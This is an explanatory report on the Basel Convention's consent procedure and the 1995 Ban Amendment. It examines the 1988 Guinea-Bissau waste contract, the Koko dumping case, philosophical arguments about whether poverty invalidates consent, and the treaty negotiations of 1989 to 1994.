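# The Basel Ban Amendment and distrust of poor states' consent to hazardous waste imports

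## How the Basel Convention asks for consent, and what the Ban Amendment forbids

The Basel Convention is the main international treaty on moving hazardous waste between countries. Governments adopted it in Basel, Switzerland, on 22 March 1989, and it took effect on 5 May 1992. *Country Status*, a table last updated in April 2026 by Basel Action Network, which campaigns against the waste trade, lists 191 Parties (the states and organisations bound by the treaty). The United States has signed the treaty but not ratified it. The Convention's central rule, prior informed consent (PIC), allows a shipment to leave only after the importing state has learned what it is and agreed in writing to take it.

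In 1995 the Parties adopted the Ban Amendment, which forbids richer states to send hazardous waste to the rest of the world, even to a government that wants it. Its supporters thought that poor states' consent was often too weak a safeguard to rely on. One can raise the same doubt about other risky things that poor states accept from rich ones, including frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models of the time and the services built on them). Governments first wrote this doubt into a treaty when they regulated the waste trade, so this report covers the law of that trade first.

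Waste counts as hazardous under the Convention if it belongs to a category in Annex I, such as lead, mercury, asbestos or clinical waste, unless it has none of the dangerous properties in Annex III, such as being toxic or corrosive. It also counts if the national law of the exporting, importing or transit state classes it as hazardous. A separate group of "other wastes", which includes household rubbish and most mixed plastic, also needs consent. The Convention uses the word "disposal" for both final disposal, such as landfill and incineration, and recovery, such as recycling and reuse.

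### The consent procedure

Article 4 of the *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes*, in InforMEA's consolidated text, allows any Party to prohibit hazardous waste imports altogether. Once that Party has told the others, they must stop their exporters from shipping to it. If a state has not prohibited imports, the exporting state must still block a shipment unless the importing state consents in writing to that specific import.

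Article 6 sets out how a state gives this consent. The exporting state, or the firm that wants to ship, first sends a written notification to the importing state and every state the waste will cross. It goes through the competent authorities, the government offices that each Party has named to handle notifications. Annex V A lists 21 items that the notification must cover, including the reason for the export, where the waste arose, its composition and most dangerous components, the quantity, the route, the insurance, and the site and method of disposal. The exporter must also pass on the information from the disposer, the firm that will treat or bury the waste, that persuaded it the waste would be handled safely, along with a technical description of the plant. The importing authority therefore judges the shipment largely on a file compiled by two firms that both want it to go ahead. An authority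 that doubts the file can ask the Convention's Secretariat for the names of consultants able to check it, but under Article 16 the Secretariat will not pay for the check.

The importing authority may then consent, consent with conditions, refuse, or ask for more information. Before anything moves, the exporting state must have written confirmation of consent, so the importing state's silence is not enough. If a transit state has waived the need for written consent, however, the shipment may cross it once 60 days have passed without a reply. The exporting state must also have confirmation that the exporter and the disposer have a contract specifying environmentally sound management, which the Convention defines as taking all practicable steps to protect health and the environment from the waste. A single consent can cover regular shipments of the same waste to the same disposer for up to 12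 months.

In June 2026, after more than thirty years, the Parties were still working out what to do when a state does not respond to a notification. *Summary of the 15th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (Ripley, 2026) records that the European Union called the consent procedure the cornerstone of the Convention at the group's meeting in Geneva that month. Tanzania, speaking for the African states, asked what counts as a failure to respond and wanted guidance on tacit consent. Mali wanted electronic notices and real-time tracking in place of paper.

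A movement document travels with the waste, and each person who takes charge of the load signs it. The disposer must tell the exporter and the exporting state's authority when the waste arrives and, later, when the disposal is complete. If they don't receive this confirmation, the exporter or the authority must notify the importing state.

Article 8 of the Convention also requires the exporting state to ensure that waste is returned if the parties cannot complete an agreed shipment under the contract and nobody can arrange another sound way to deal with the waste. The limit is normally 90 days from the importing state's notice. Under Article 9, the limit is 30 days for illegal traffic where the exporter or the producer of the waste is at fault. Illegal traffic includes shipments without notification or consent, and shipments for which someone obtained consent "through falsification, misrepresentation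 or fraud". False documents can therefore invalidate consent, but the importing state's financial need or lack of expertise cannot, and Article 9 does not list bribery separately.

Even under the 1989 rules, the importing state's consent was necessary but not sufficient. Article 4 forbids a state to allow an export of waste if it has reason to believe that the importer will not manage it soundly, and the exporting state cannot transfer its responsibility for sound management to the importer. A European government was therefore already supposed to consider whether an African or Asian state that had consented would manage the waste soundly. It judged each shipment separately on whatever evidence it had, which was often the same file the importing state had relied on when it consented.

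### The ban

The Ban Amendment replaces that case-by-case judgement with a flat prohibition. The certified copy, which Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office published as *Amendment to the Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements* (2024), contains one new preamble paragraph, a new Article 4A and a new Annex VII. The annex is a single line covering members of the OECD (the organisation of mostly rich industrial economies), members of what is now the European Union, and Liechtenstein. It is based on membership rather than income, so it covers Mexico but not Singapore.

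Article 4A obliges every Party in Annex VII to prohibit exports of hazardous waste for final disposal to any state outside the annex, with no transition period. It gave the same Parties until 31 December 1997 to phase out exports to those states for recovery. The amendment came into force on 5 December 2019, long after that deadline, so a state that it binds today must observe both prohibitions in full. The prohibition on exports for final disposal is slightly broader, because it includes waste that is hazardous only under a national law, while the one on exports for recovery covers only waste that is hazardous by the Convention's own lists.

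An importing government cannot exempt a shipment from the ban by agreeing to it. Under the older rule in Article 4, the exporting state must stop a shipment *if* the importing state does not consent, so written consent lifts that duty. Article 4A has no such condition. In the Basel Convention's *Questions and Answers (Q&A) related the Ban Amendment*, the Secretariat explains that the drafters did not write the amendment from the importer's side, and that it gives importing states no express rights or duties. The importer therefore has no right under the ban that it could waive. Under the Secretariat's step-by-step guide for traders in the Basel Convention's *Further resources*, a trader first checks for restrictions and prohibitions, and the consent procedure applies only once it is clear that the movement can proceed, so a banned shipment never reaches it.

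The ban does not bind some rich states, because under Article 17 of the Convention an amendment takes effect only for Parties that accept it. The Secretariat confirms that an OECD member that has not accepted the Ban Amendment is not obliged to prohibit the exports the amendment covers. Basel Action Network's table lists Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea as Parties to the Convention that have not ratified the ban.

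### One load of lead, under three sets of rules

In an invented case, a firm in Hamburg has 200 tonnes of spent lead-acid batteries, a smelter in the Ghanaian port of Tema offers to buy them for the metal, and Ghana's government is content for the smelter to have them. Lead is an Annex I category under the Convention, and the more detailed list in Annex VIII classes waste lead-acid batteries, whole or crushed, as hazardous. Reclaiming metal is a form of recovery. This example leaves Ghana's domestic law aside.

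If only the 1989 rules applied, the Hamburg firm would notify Ghana through the German authority. The Ghanaian official could ask how the smelter captures its fumes and what happens to the acid, and could attach conditions or refuse. Even if the official consented and confirmed the contract, the ship could sail only if the German authority had no reason to think the smelter would mishandle the batteries. The smelter would report the arrival and later the recycling. If the contract fell through and no other safe outlet could be found, Germany would have to ensure that the batteries were returned.

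With the ban in force, the German authority must refuse the export, because Germany accepted the amendment in 2002, the Convention lists the batteries as hazardous, and Ghana is outside Annex VII. This holds even if Ghana's consent is sincere and well informed and the smelter is the best in West Africa, since whether Article 4A applies depends on the type of waste and on whether each country is in the annex. Ghana also accepted the amendment, in 2005, but Germany would have to refuse even if Ghana had not, because the ban covers exports to every state outside the annex. The ban would not apply to a buyer in Mexico, because Mexico and Germany both belong to the OECD, whose members trade hazardous waste for recovery under their own consent rules.

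A seller in Osaka could send the batteries to Tema if Ghana consented and the shipment passed Japan's own checks, because Japan has been a Party to the Convention since 1993 but has not ratified the ban. *Matters listed in Article 3, items (i) to (iv) of the Law*, from Japan's Ministry of the Environment, requires written consent from an importing state outside the OECD and a finding that the disposer can treat the waste to a standard at least as high as Japan's. Japan tightened its checks after Asian countries had sent back a growing number of shipments. The environment minister now considers factors such as the foreign plant's structure, environmental compliance record and pollution controls, according to the ministry's *Export from Japan*. In April 2026 the Japanese Cabinet approved a bill to require the minister's confirmation for scrap metal exports, after consultations that touched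 on illegal exports of waste lead-acid batteries, as the metals news service SMM reported in *Japan's Waste Disposal Law Amendment*.

So batteries bound for a smelter in Ghana, with the Ghanaian government's consent, can lawfully be shipped from Osaka but not from Hamburg. Japanese officials still have to judge whether the particular smelter is good enough. The treaty bars Germany from exporting the batteries there whatever the smelter's quality, so Germany avoids the risk of relying on unreliable paperwork but also cannot use a good smelter.

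### Where consent still decides

Outside the ban, prior informed consent remains the Convention's rule. It applies to trade among Annex VII states, unless they have agreed on comparable rules of their own, as OECD members have for waste sent for recovery. It also applies to trade among states outside the annex, to exports from those states to richer countries, and to the "other wastes", which Article 4A does not cover.

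This last group grew on 1 January 2025, when amendments on electronic waste that the Parties had adopted in 2022 took effect. Discarded electronics with dangerous components or contamination now fall under entry A1181, and all other electronic waste falls under entry Y49. Both need consent, but the Basel Convention Secretariat's answers on the amendments state that the ban applies only to the hazardous entry. Article 4A therefore doesn't prohibit a German firm from exporting non-hazardous circuit boards, though the firm needs the importing state's written agreement. Ansari (2026), in *Solving the Wrong Problem?*, describes the change as closing a loophole that had let exporters move such goods without asking anyone. She cites an estimate that 3.3 billion kilograms of electronic waste went from high-income to middle- and low-income countries in 2022, much of it undocumented. A consent rule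 can do little about undeclared shipments or waste that exporters pass off as second-hand equipment.

The electronic waste rules apply to every Party except those that gave notice of non-acceptance, while the ban applies only to Parties that ratified it.

Importing states can go further than the Convention. Ghana's Environmental Protection Act of January 2025 makes imports of electronic waste subject to the consent of the national regulator. *Ghana Passes the Environmental Protection Act, 2025* (2025), by the law firm Templars, says that, among other conditions, the exporting country must be in Africa and not in Annex VII. Malaysia told the June 2026 meeting that it had banned all imports of electronic waste. Importing states can reverse these restrictions, whereas under the Ban Amendment the exporting side must refuse, regardless of what the importer decides.

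### Three objections to relying on consent

The new preamble paragraph justifies the ban by the "high risk" that hazardous waste sent abroad, especially to developing countries, will not be managed soundly after it arrives. People who distrust importers' consent have also had other concerns, so it helps to distinguish three objections.

The poverty objection is that a state's consent does not count when need leaves it no acceptable alternative. A government desperate for foreign currency may agree to import waste that it would refuse if it could raise the money another way.

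The capacity objection is that a state's consent does not count if the state cannot assess the waste or manage it safely. The state may have no laboratory to test a shipment, or no plant fit to treat it.

The corruption objection is that consent does not count when the official who gives it acts for his own benefit rather than for the people the waste would harm. He may know exactly what the waste contains and approve the import because someone has bribed him.

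## Guinea-Bissau's 1988 waste contract and consent under poverty

In early 1988 a group of foreign firms offered Guinea-Bissau, a West African country of just under a million people, about $600 million to bury 15 million tonnes of hazardous waste there. The government briefly agreed, then withdrew. Its minister of trade and tourism explained the agreement by saying "We need money". Puckett (1997), who campaigned for the ban at Basel Action Network, cites the remark in *The Basel Ban* as an example of the pressure on indebted states to take waste for cash. The Basel Convention and its consent procedure did not exist yet, but the government did consent in the ordinary sense, and it did so out of need, as the poverty objection describes.

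### The offer and the withdrawal

On 19 May 1988 the European Parliament demanded that Guinea-Bissau's waste contract be cancelled. Its resolution on toxic waste exports to the Third World, *Entschließung zum Export giftiger Abfälle in die Dritte Welt* (1988), gives the terms. European and American companies would bring in three million tonnes of industrial waste a year for at least five years, and the country would receive about $120 million a year. That comes to $40 a tonne, which The Christian Science Monitor's *Dumping on Africa* also reported in July.

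The firms' identities are less clear. El Temps (1990), a Catalan magazine, counted one Swiss company and two English ones. *Dumping on the Developing World* (1989), in the American environmental newsletter Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, mentions two British companies and describes the cargo as tanning and pharmaceutical waste. According to *World News*, the newsletter of the international fishworkers' organisation ICSF, an American firm called Lindaco asked the US Environmental Protection Agency for permission to export three to six million tons. Noyes, in *International Transfer of Toxic Waste*, drew on a *Newsweek* report of November 1988 for a more alarming list of the waste's contents, which included arsenic, phosgene and methyl isocyanate, the gas that escaped at Bhopal. He also quotes the contract, which described its disposal plan as "100 percent ecological". The operators would dig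 "a large hole", separate the products with layers of earth, cover the hole when full and start another.

Most accounts give 15 million tonnes, though The Christian Science Monitor's *Nigeria Gets Tough on Toxic Dumping* gives 12 million. Rachel's Hazardous Waste News dates the signing to February 1989, which must be a slip for 1988, since the European Parliament was already discussing the contract in May 1988. Sources disagree on how the payment compared with national income. Puckett puts the $600 million total at four times the gross national product, which implies an annual product of $150 million. The European Parliament said that one year's payment of $120 million exceeded the annual product, which would make the total more than five times that product. Either way, the firms were offering close to the country's entire annual product each year. Noyes relays an estimate that the total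 was twice the foreign debt and 35 times annual exports, so a single year's payment would have been about seven times annual exports.

The sources also disagree about how far the deal went. The European Parliament and the American newsletter describe a contract, while The Christian Science Monitor reported in July that Guinea-Bissau had suspended negotiations. Lipman (2002), in *A Dirty Dilemma*, says the parties never concluded the contract. Puckett's wording, that the government "briefly agreed", fits most of this evidence.

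Lipman attributes the withdrawal to public concern within Guinea-Bissau, but most other accounts attribute it to pressure from abroad. In a May 1988 resolution, the Organisation of African Unity (OAU), to which nearly all African states belonged, declared waste dumping a crime against Africa and told members with such contracts to end them. ICSF says that Guinea-Bissau followed this instruction. According to Noyes, the government withdrew "regretfully" after pressure from its West African neighbours. In *Sustainable Development or Environmental Imperialism?*, a Georgetown University teaching case, Montgomery likewise finds that political pressure, especially from overseas, ended the plan, and that nobody had determined that the environmental risks outweighed the economic benefits. Outside pressure seems the better explanation, because Guinea-Bissau was a one-party state in 1988 and public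 opposition had few ways to force the government to withdraw.

Cox (2010), in *The Trafigura Case and the System of Prior Informed Consent*, confuses this contract with another case, writing that a Guinean-Norwegian firm dumped incinerator ash from Philadelphia in Guinea-Bissau in 1986 and called it raw material for bricks. The ash went to Guinea, the country to the south. Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, which describes both cases, reports that a Norwegian ship left 15,000 tons of ash on Kassa Island, off the Guinean capital Conakry, in March 1988, and that the firm removed it by July. The Christian Science Monitor and Noyes also place the ash in Guinea. The distinction matters for the argument about consent because the ash importers relied on false papers, while Guinea-Bissau's government knew it was negotiating over waste.

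### Koko, where no state agreed

The other African scandal of 1988 also involved false papers. A farmer in Koko, a small Nigerian port, rented out his land to an Italian company for $100 a month. By Cox's account, the company told him it wanted to store fertiliser. The company's barrels contained polychlorinated biphenyls (toxic industrial oils) and asbestos. Lipman reports that the shipping label read "substances relating to the building trade". Rachel's Hazardous Waste News puts the quantity at 3,800 tons. The load would have earned about $152,000 at Guinea-Bissau's price. Nigerian students in Italy saw the story in Italian newspapers and alerted their government.

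Many of the drums were leaking by then. Lipman records that workers who packed them for the return to Italy suffered severe chemical burns and partial paralysis, and that the authorities declared land within 500 metres of the dump unsafe. The Christian Science Monitor reported that corrupt port officials had helped the shipment through, but a customs officer who takes a bribe to let in mislabelled drums is not consenting on behalf of his country.

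Koko is therefore a poor argument against relying on consent. Prior informed consent is a remedy for this kind of deception. If the Italian firm had followed such a rule, the Nigerian government could have refused the waste. The rule would have made much less difference in Guinea-Bissau, where the government was willing to sign the contract.

### Who gains at $40 a tonne

Puckett reports that landfilling hazardous waste in the United States cost $15 a ton in 1980 and $250 in 1989. An American company that sent a tonne to Guinea-Bissau for $40 instead would have saved about $210, or $3.15 billion over the whole contract, before shipping, insurance and brokers' fees. The waste producers would have kept whatever remained after those expenses. Noyes reports that Richard Zeff, a Detroit lawyer who helped arrange the deal, stood to make as much as $400 million in one year. If the firms shipped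 three million tonnes that year, he would have made up to $133 a tonne, more than three times Guinea-Bissau's $40.

$40 was a good price by the standards of the trade. Lipman cites 1988 prices of $2.50 to $50 a ton in developing countries and $100 to $2,000 in the OECD, and a Gibraltar firm had agreed to pay Benin only $2.50. Whether it was a good price for Guinea-Bissau depends on how much damage each tonne would have done there. The table shows the calculation for three invented levels of harm, in dollars per tonne, excluding shipping costs.

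| Harm per tonne | Guinea-Bissau's net result | Exporting side's saving | Both together | Guinea-Bissau over 15 million tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | +$30 | +$210 | +$240 | +$450 million |
| $100 | −$60 | +$210 | +$150 | −$900 million |
| $300 | −$260 | +$210 | −$50 | −$3.9 billion |

If the waste does $10 of harm a tonne, both sides gain, though the exporting side gets seven-eighths of the benefit. At $100, Guinea-Bissau loses, but there is still a net gain on paper because the exporters save more than the country loses. They could compensate it and still profit, but the $40 price does not require them to. At $300, the trade causes a net loss and continues only because the people who profit from it do not pay for the damage.

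Nobody seems to have estimated the real figure before the government agreed, but conditions at the site suggest it was high. The European Parliament considered the wet climate and swampy ground unsuitable for large-scale storage of hazardous waste. ICSF adds that the soil in the area was very absorbent and that tides regularly flooded nearly a third of the country. Noyes points out that treatment is expensive in rich countries because of safeguards against these harms. If the hole in Guinea-Bissau was cheap because it had no liner or drains, part of the sender's $210 saving came at the expense of people who drank from nearby wells.

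Those people might not have seen the money. The treasury would have collected it for five years, while the waste stayed in the ground near Farim, a farming area where the European Community was paying for rural development. Nigeria's president, Ibrahim Babangida, told the OAU in May 1988 that no government had the right, whatever the inducement, to "mortgage the destiny of future generations of African children".

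### The case for the trade

The best-known defence of sending waste to poor countries is a World Bank memo of December 1991, signed by Lawrence Summers, then the Bank's chief economist. The memo calls the economic logic of dumping toxic waste in the lowest-wage country "impeccable" and gives three reasons for moving polluting industries to poor countries. First, if the cost of pollution is measured by the earnings lost to illness and death, it is lowest where wages are lowest. Second, the first units of pollution probably do less damage than later ones, so it is better to put them somewhere clean. Third, people care more about a clean environment as they grow richer, so a slightly higher risk of a cancer of old age matters less where a fifth of children die before the age of five.

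After the memo leaked, Brazil's environment minister, José Lutzenberger, told the Bank that the reasoning was "perfectly logical but totally insane". Summers later said he had meant to provoke debate among colleagues. Lant Pritchett, an economist on his staff, said he had written the text himself and that the leaked version left out the context that made its irony clear. These explanations affect how to judge Summers, but the argument should still be answered even if nobody at the Bank believed it.

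Its weakest part is measuring harm by lost earnings. Puckett puts Guinea-Bissau's national product at about $160 a person, so thirty years of that income, without discounting, is $4,800. Taken literally, the method would count the $600 million contract as a gain for Guinea-Bissau until the waste had killed about 125,000 adults, more than one in eight of the population. The figure for harm is low because the victims are poor, regardless of what the waste does to them.

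The argument is better if it rests on what poor people would choose for themselves rather than on lost earnings. Guinea-Bissau in the 1980s had roughly the child mortality that the memo describes. A parent there might reasonably accept a small risk of cancer at sixty in return for a clinic and vaccines now, and a government that spent $120 million a year well could have saved many lives. Anyone who would forbid the exchange has to explain why the parent's judgement should not decide the question.

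The philosopher Daniel Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson use the memo in *Economic Analysis, Moral Philosophy, and Public Policy* (2006) to show how moral assumptions enter an argument that looks purely technical. Economists commonly treat a person's willingness to accept a price as evidence that the exchange makes him better off. But it is evidence of this only if he understands what he is getting and is trying to serve his own interests. Concluding that the Bank should encourage an exchange because it would increase welfare also requires assuming that fairness and rights do not count against it.

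Both gaps are wide in this case. Even if every parent near Farim would have accepted the exchange, nobody asked them. The minister who needed money made the choice, relying on a contract that described a pit as free of danger. The argument also leaves open who should receive the gains. In the second row of the table, Guinea-Bissau loses $60 on every tonne, yet the exchange still passes a test based only on total monetary gain.

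### Coercion, exploitation and an unjust background

Someone who says that poverty spoiled Guinea-Bissau's consent may mean that the firms coerced the government, that they exploited it, or that they bargained with it under unjust background conditions. These claims require different evidence, and only some support a ban.

Coercion is the hardest to establish. Robert Nozick argued in "Coercion" (1969) that a threat, unlike an offer, makes someone who refuses worse off than he would otherwise have been. The waste firms made an offer. Guinea-Bissau was no poorer after turning it down, and none of the accounts mentions any retaliation. The only parties known to have pressured the government wanted it to refuse.

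A defender of the poverty objection can reply that a choice may be involuntary even without a threat. In *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004), the philosopher Serena Olsaretti argued that a choice is not voluntary if a person makes it because he has no acceptable alternative. This is close to the poverty objection as campaigners use it. But a patient who agrees to an operation because he will otherwise die has no acceptable alternative either, and the surgeon may rely on the patient's consent. So a lack of alternatives cannot invalidate consent by itself. The difference between the waste broker and the surgeon must lie in the terms of the deal, the harm it does, or how the other party became desperate.

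The charge of exploitation is about the terms of the deal. Alan Wertheimer argued in *Exploitation* (1996), the standard treatment, that a deal can be exploitative even when both sides agree to it and benefit, if one of them takes an unfair share. The deal in the first row of the table could be an example. Guinea-Bissau gains $30 a tonne and the exporting side $210, less its costs, probably because a government with $17 million a year in exports could not hold out for more. The complaint is plausible, but the obvious remedy is a higher price. A treaty that set a minimum payment of $150 a tonne would answer it without keeping the waste out of the swamp.

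The claim about an unjust background concerns the causes of the poverty. Puckett blames the poverty on debt and on falling prices for the raw materials that poor countries sold, and Guinea-Bissau had won its independence from Portugal only in 1974, after a long war. If rich states helped to cause the poverty, it seems wrong for them to profit from consent that the poverty produced. The claim also reopens the question of coercion, because Nozick's baseline is partly moral. If creditor governments owed Guinea-Bissau debt relief but told it to earn the money by taking their waste instead, they would be threatening to withhold something they owed. This argument is hard to apply to the Detroit lawyer and the Swiss company, because they were not the creditors.

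This claim also applies too broadly if it stands alone. Guinea-Bissau sold fishing rights to European fleets out of the same poverty and with the same history, and few people think this made the fishing agreements void. The waste contract differed because it risked grave and lasting harm to people who had no part in making it.

In *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale* (2010), the philosopher Debra Satz calls a market "noxious" when it does badly on some of four tests: whether some participants are so needy that they will accept almost any terms, whether some know too little or have others deciding for them, whether the market does extreme harm to individuals, and whether it does extreme harm to society. The waste contract does badly on need and agency, and probably on harm to individuals. The fishing agreements also involve need, but much less of the other problems. On this view, poverty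 is a reason for suspicion, but it is decisive only when combined with serious harm, ignorance or unrepresentative decision-makers.

### Whether refusing the trade helps a poor state

A defender of the trade can reply that taking away an option does not make a poor state richer. Guinea-Bissau accepted the waste because its other choices were worse, and after it withdrew it had only those. In October 1989 its creditors met in the Paris Club, where governments renegotiate the debts that other governments owe them. The Paris Club's *Guinea-Bissau* (1989) shows that they renegotiated $21 million of debt on terms with a cancellation rate of 33%, so they wrote off at most about $7 million, less than 6% of what the contract would have paid in a year. Lipman, who supports the ban, concedes that it may endanger the livelihoods of the people it is meant to protect. Importing governments have also called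 such a ban paternalistic.

The reply is strong if the harm amounted to less than $40 a tonne and the money would have reached the people who bore it. Henry Shue's "Exporting Hazards" (1981) gives the best reason not to treat it as decisive. Shue wrote about firms that moved dangerous production to poor countries, where they could omit safeguards the law required at home. He began from the principle that nobody may inflict serious harm on others, and denied that supplying jobs and income exempts a firm from it. On this approach, the main question is what the exporter may do, and the importer's lack of better options does not answer it.

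The exporting companies had much better options. They could have paid $250 a tonne for disposal at home, or built a landfill in Guinea-Bissau to American standards and still paid the $40. Guinea-Bissau faced a choice between this contract and nothing only because the companies preferred to save the money. Shue's *Basic Rights* (1980) describes a closer case. A landowner signs a contract to grow flowers for export instead of beans, the price of beans rises, and the village's children go hungry. Both parties agreed freely and gained, but the children were not parties to the contract. A farmer near the dump would have been in the children's position, and his government's need for money could not make the harm to him permissible.

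This does not fully answer the reply. Governments regularly accept risks for citizens who have not individually agreed to them, for example by licensing a mine. Shue's argument is strongest when the harm is severe and the government has done little to investigate it or to compensate the victims. All of that was true of the 1988 contract, but it need not be true of every hazardous waste import.

Satz can dispute the assumption that the option to sell leaves everything else unchanged. Her example is the sale of kidneys in parts of India, where moneylenders came to treat a borrower's kidney as security. This made it harder for poor people who did not want to sell a kidney to get a loan. A legal trade in landfill space could have a similar effect. Creditors might ask why an indebted government with empty land had not sold landfill space, and governments would bid against one another, as Benin's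 price of $2.50 suggests they were already doing. A ban that covers every poor state removes that pressure. The pressure from creditors is a prediction, since no source shows that they ever made such a demand.

Satz also accepts that a ban can be the wrong response to a noxious market, because it may leave needy people worse off without reducing their need. That seems right for Guinea-Bissau. The likely damage was a good reason to stop the contract, but stopping it did not fulfil whatever obligations richer countries had to a state poor enough to have considered signing it.

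### Defective consent in treaty law

In the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states agreed on rules for when their consent to a treaty does not bind them. Under Article 52, a treaty is void if one side obtained it by threatening or using force in breach of the United Nations Charter. Under Article 51, a state's consent has no legal effect if someone obtained it by coercing the state's representative. If another negotiating state deceived a state by fraud or corrupted its representative, Articles 49 and 50 let the injured state invoke this as a ground for escaping the treaty, unless it learned the facts and then accepted the treaty anyway.

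The text does not mention economic pressure. At the conference that drafted the Convention, nineteen African, Asian and Latin American states proposed defining force to include economic and political pressure. Western governments objected that almost any hard bargain might then be open to challenge. The sponsors withdrew the proposal in return for a separate declaration condemning military, political and economic coercion in treaty-making. The declaration is attached to the conference's final act and is not part of the Convention.

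These rules apply to the waste trade only by analogy, because neither the 1988 contract nor a consent under the Basel Convention is a treaty. The contract was between a government and private companies, and a consent is an official's permission for a shipment. Even the rejected proposal would not have covered Guinea-Bissau's case, since it dealt with pressure that one state puts on another, and the country was already poor when the waste firms approached it.

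Treating need as a defect in consent has a practical drawback. A rule that released Guinea-Bissau from the waste contract because it was poor could also have released it from the 1989 debt agreement, another bargain that a desperate government struck with richer parties. Lenders and buyers would then have learned to avoid governments whose promises did not hold. The Ban Amendment does not have this problem, because it leaves the importing state's consent valid and forbids the exporter to act on it.

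## The decisions of 1994 and 1995 to stop relying on importers' consent

African governments asked for a ban on waste exports while the Basel Convention was still a draft. Industrial countries refused in 1989 and then gave way in stages between 1992 and 1995. Puckett wrote the fullest account of these meetings. He coordinated Greenpeace's toxics campaigns at the time and lobbied for the ban, so the official records are a useful check on his account.

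### The demand of 1989 and the Bamako Convention

According to Setiawan (2024), in *The Basel Convention as an Evolving Treaty Regime*, a Jamaican delegate first proposed a total ban in 1988, arguing that developing countries could not manage the waste they would receive. The African states took up the idea and pressed for an end to all hazardous waste shipments between countries.

In a history for the United Nations, Katharina Kummer Peiry (2010), then the Convention's executive secretary, explains why the push for a complete ban failed. Industrial countries did most of the world's waste trade with one another and wanted to keep trading recyclable materials. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which convened the talks, also opposed a complete ban, because some waste is safer to treat abroad than at home. Developing countries and campaigners called this a betrayal.

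As the ceremony to adopt the Convention opened in March 1989, a speaker for the president of Mali, who chaired the OAU, announced that the African states would not sign yet because the text was too weak. West Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States also put off signing, for the opposite reason. The negotiators accepted Greenpeace's suggested compromise, a clause requiring the Parties to reconsider a ban at regular intervals.

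The African states acted before the first review. In December 1989 they and the Caribbean and Pacific states concluded the Lomé IV Convention with the European Community, which promised to stop exporting hazardous waste to them. In return, they promised not to import it from anywhere. In January 1991 twelve African states adopted the Bamako Convention, which bans all imports into Africa of hazardous and radioactive waste, and of products that the country of manufacture has banned for health or environmental reasons. It took effect in April 1998. Basel Action Network's *A Chronology of the Basel Ban* counts three countries with national import bans in 1986, 33 in 1988 and 88 in 1992.

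These governments had already refused consent, and the Basel Convention required exporting Parties to respect their refusal. But many exporters were not yet Parties. Germany, which Puckett calls the world's largest exporter of waste, became a full member only in July 1995. Until then, an African import ban depended largely on African customs officers finding the waste after it had left Europe.

### The partial request of 1992

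The Parties first met in Piriápolis, Uruguay, in late 1992, when there were only 35 of them. The G-77, the main group of developing countries at the United Nations, asked for a total ban that included waste for recycling. India's delegate, A. Bhattacharjya, said that rich countries had been asking poor ones, for the global good, to stop cutting down forests and using ozone-destroying chemicals. He asked the rich countries to "keep your own waste". UNEP's head, Mostafa Tolba, also called for an end to shipments from North to South, although his agency had opposed a worldwide ban three years earlier.

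Setiawan reports that OECD members disliked a rule that divided the Parties into two groups, and had just agreed rules for trading recyclable waste among themselves. According to a minister's answer in Hansard, *HC Deb 17 December 1992 vol 216 c511W* (1992), Britain presented the European position that the Community would forbid most exports for final disposal but only control exports for recovery. Denmark, which was about to take over the Community's presidency, intended to seek a ban on waste exports to all developing countries.

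In *Text I/22* (1992), the Basel Convention Conference of the Parties only *requested* industrialised countries to stop exporting hazardous waste to developing countries for disposal. This was weaker than the partial ban that Puckett describes. Shipments for recycling could continue under the consent procedure while a technical group studied them. The Parties also requested developing countries to prohibit hazardous waste imports from industrialised countries, with no exception for recycling, so they were asking poor countries to refuse shipments that rich countries could still offer.

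### Greenpeace's counts

Greenpeace had been collecting reports of hazardous waste deals between OECD and non-OECD countries. Puckett gives the yearly totals and the share of schemes whose promoters said the waste would be recycled or put to some other use. The last column of the table estimates how many schemes were promoted without such a claim, assuming the share applies to the full count.

| Year | Known schemes | Labelled as recycling or further use | Implied number without the label |
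|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 76 | 76% | 18 |
| 1990 | 118 | 83% | 20 |
| 1991 | 113 | 87% | 15 |
| 1992 | 285 | 88% | 34 |
| 1993 | 146 | 89% | 16 |

Among schemes with a reported destination, the share was only 36% for 1980 to 1988. If the later figures are roughly right, the 1992 request covered about one deal in nine. Greenpeace also examined more than 50 recycling operations outside the OECD. It said that some were shams whose operators dumped or burned the waste, and that the rest recovered some material but polluted their surroundings.

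The totals are weak evidence of how much waste moved. Greenpeace counted proposals as well as completed shipments, and it counted a deal for one truckload the same as a deal for a million tonnes. It was also a party to the dispute, and it was likely to find more schemes when it investigated more. In 1992, the year of the peak, it published reports on waste exports to Romania and the Baltic states. Puckett himself says the data are "hardly conclusive", though he thinks they understate the trade.

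The rise in the recycling share is more informative than the rise in the total, because looking harder would raise the total without necessarily changing the share. But traders may have relabelled waste they would once have dumped openly, or they may have moved into real but dirty metal recovery. Either would have been a problem for a rule that banned only disposal.

### Geneva, March 1994

By the second meeting, in Geneva, there were 65 Parties. *A Victory for Environment and Justice* (Puckett and Fogel, 1994), written for Greenpeace, gives a day-by-day account of the meeting. There were three proposals: the G-77 wanted a total ban, Denmark wanted one by 1995, and the European Union wanted to ban exports for disposal and publish a list of developing countries willing to take particular wastes for recycling.

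The European proposal would have kept consent as the test for recycling, with each willing government declaring its consent publicly. Senegal's delegate, Bakary Kante, called it "a mixture of nonsense". The G-77's chair, Devanesan Nesiah of Sri Lanka, said that the loopholes in such proposals would send waste "from countries that can cope, to countries that cannot". The G-77 decided to negotiate only the ban's starting date and made clear it would call a vote if necessary.

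China asked to co-sponsor the G-77's text, and ten countries of Central and Eastern Europe then backed a total ban. Their support mattered because all three drafts restricted exports to "non-OECD" rather than "developing" countries, so that traders could not redirect waste to the former Eastern bloc.

Greenpeace had named seven main opponents of the ban: Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States, which took part without being a Party. The Netherlands gave way first. Italy then offered a compromise text that looked like the old European proposal but contained a full ban, and the EU's environment ministers, meeting in Brussels, accepted it. Germany yielded once it was outvoted, and Britain was the last member state to yield. Australia, Canada, Japan and the United States were left, and they could do little except delay the ban on recycling exports until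 the end of 1997.

Setiawan, drawing on the official report, adds a reason why the opponents let the decision through. Japan, Australia and Canada indicated in statements that they did not regard it as an amendment to the Convention, and on that view it did not directly change their obligations. The Parties therefore adopted the decision by consensus without agreeing on whether it bound them.

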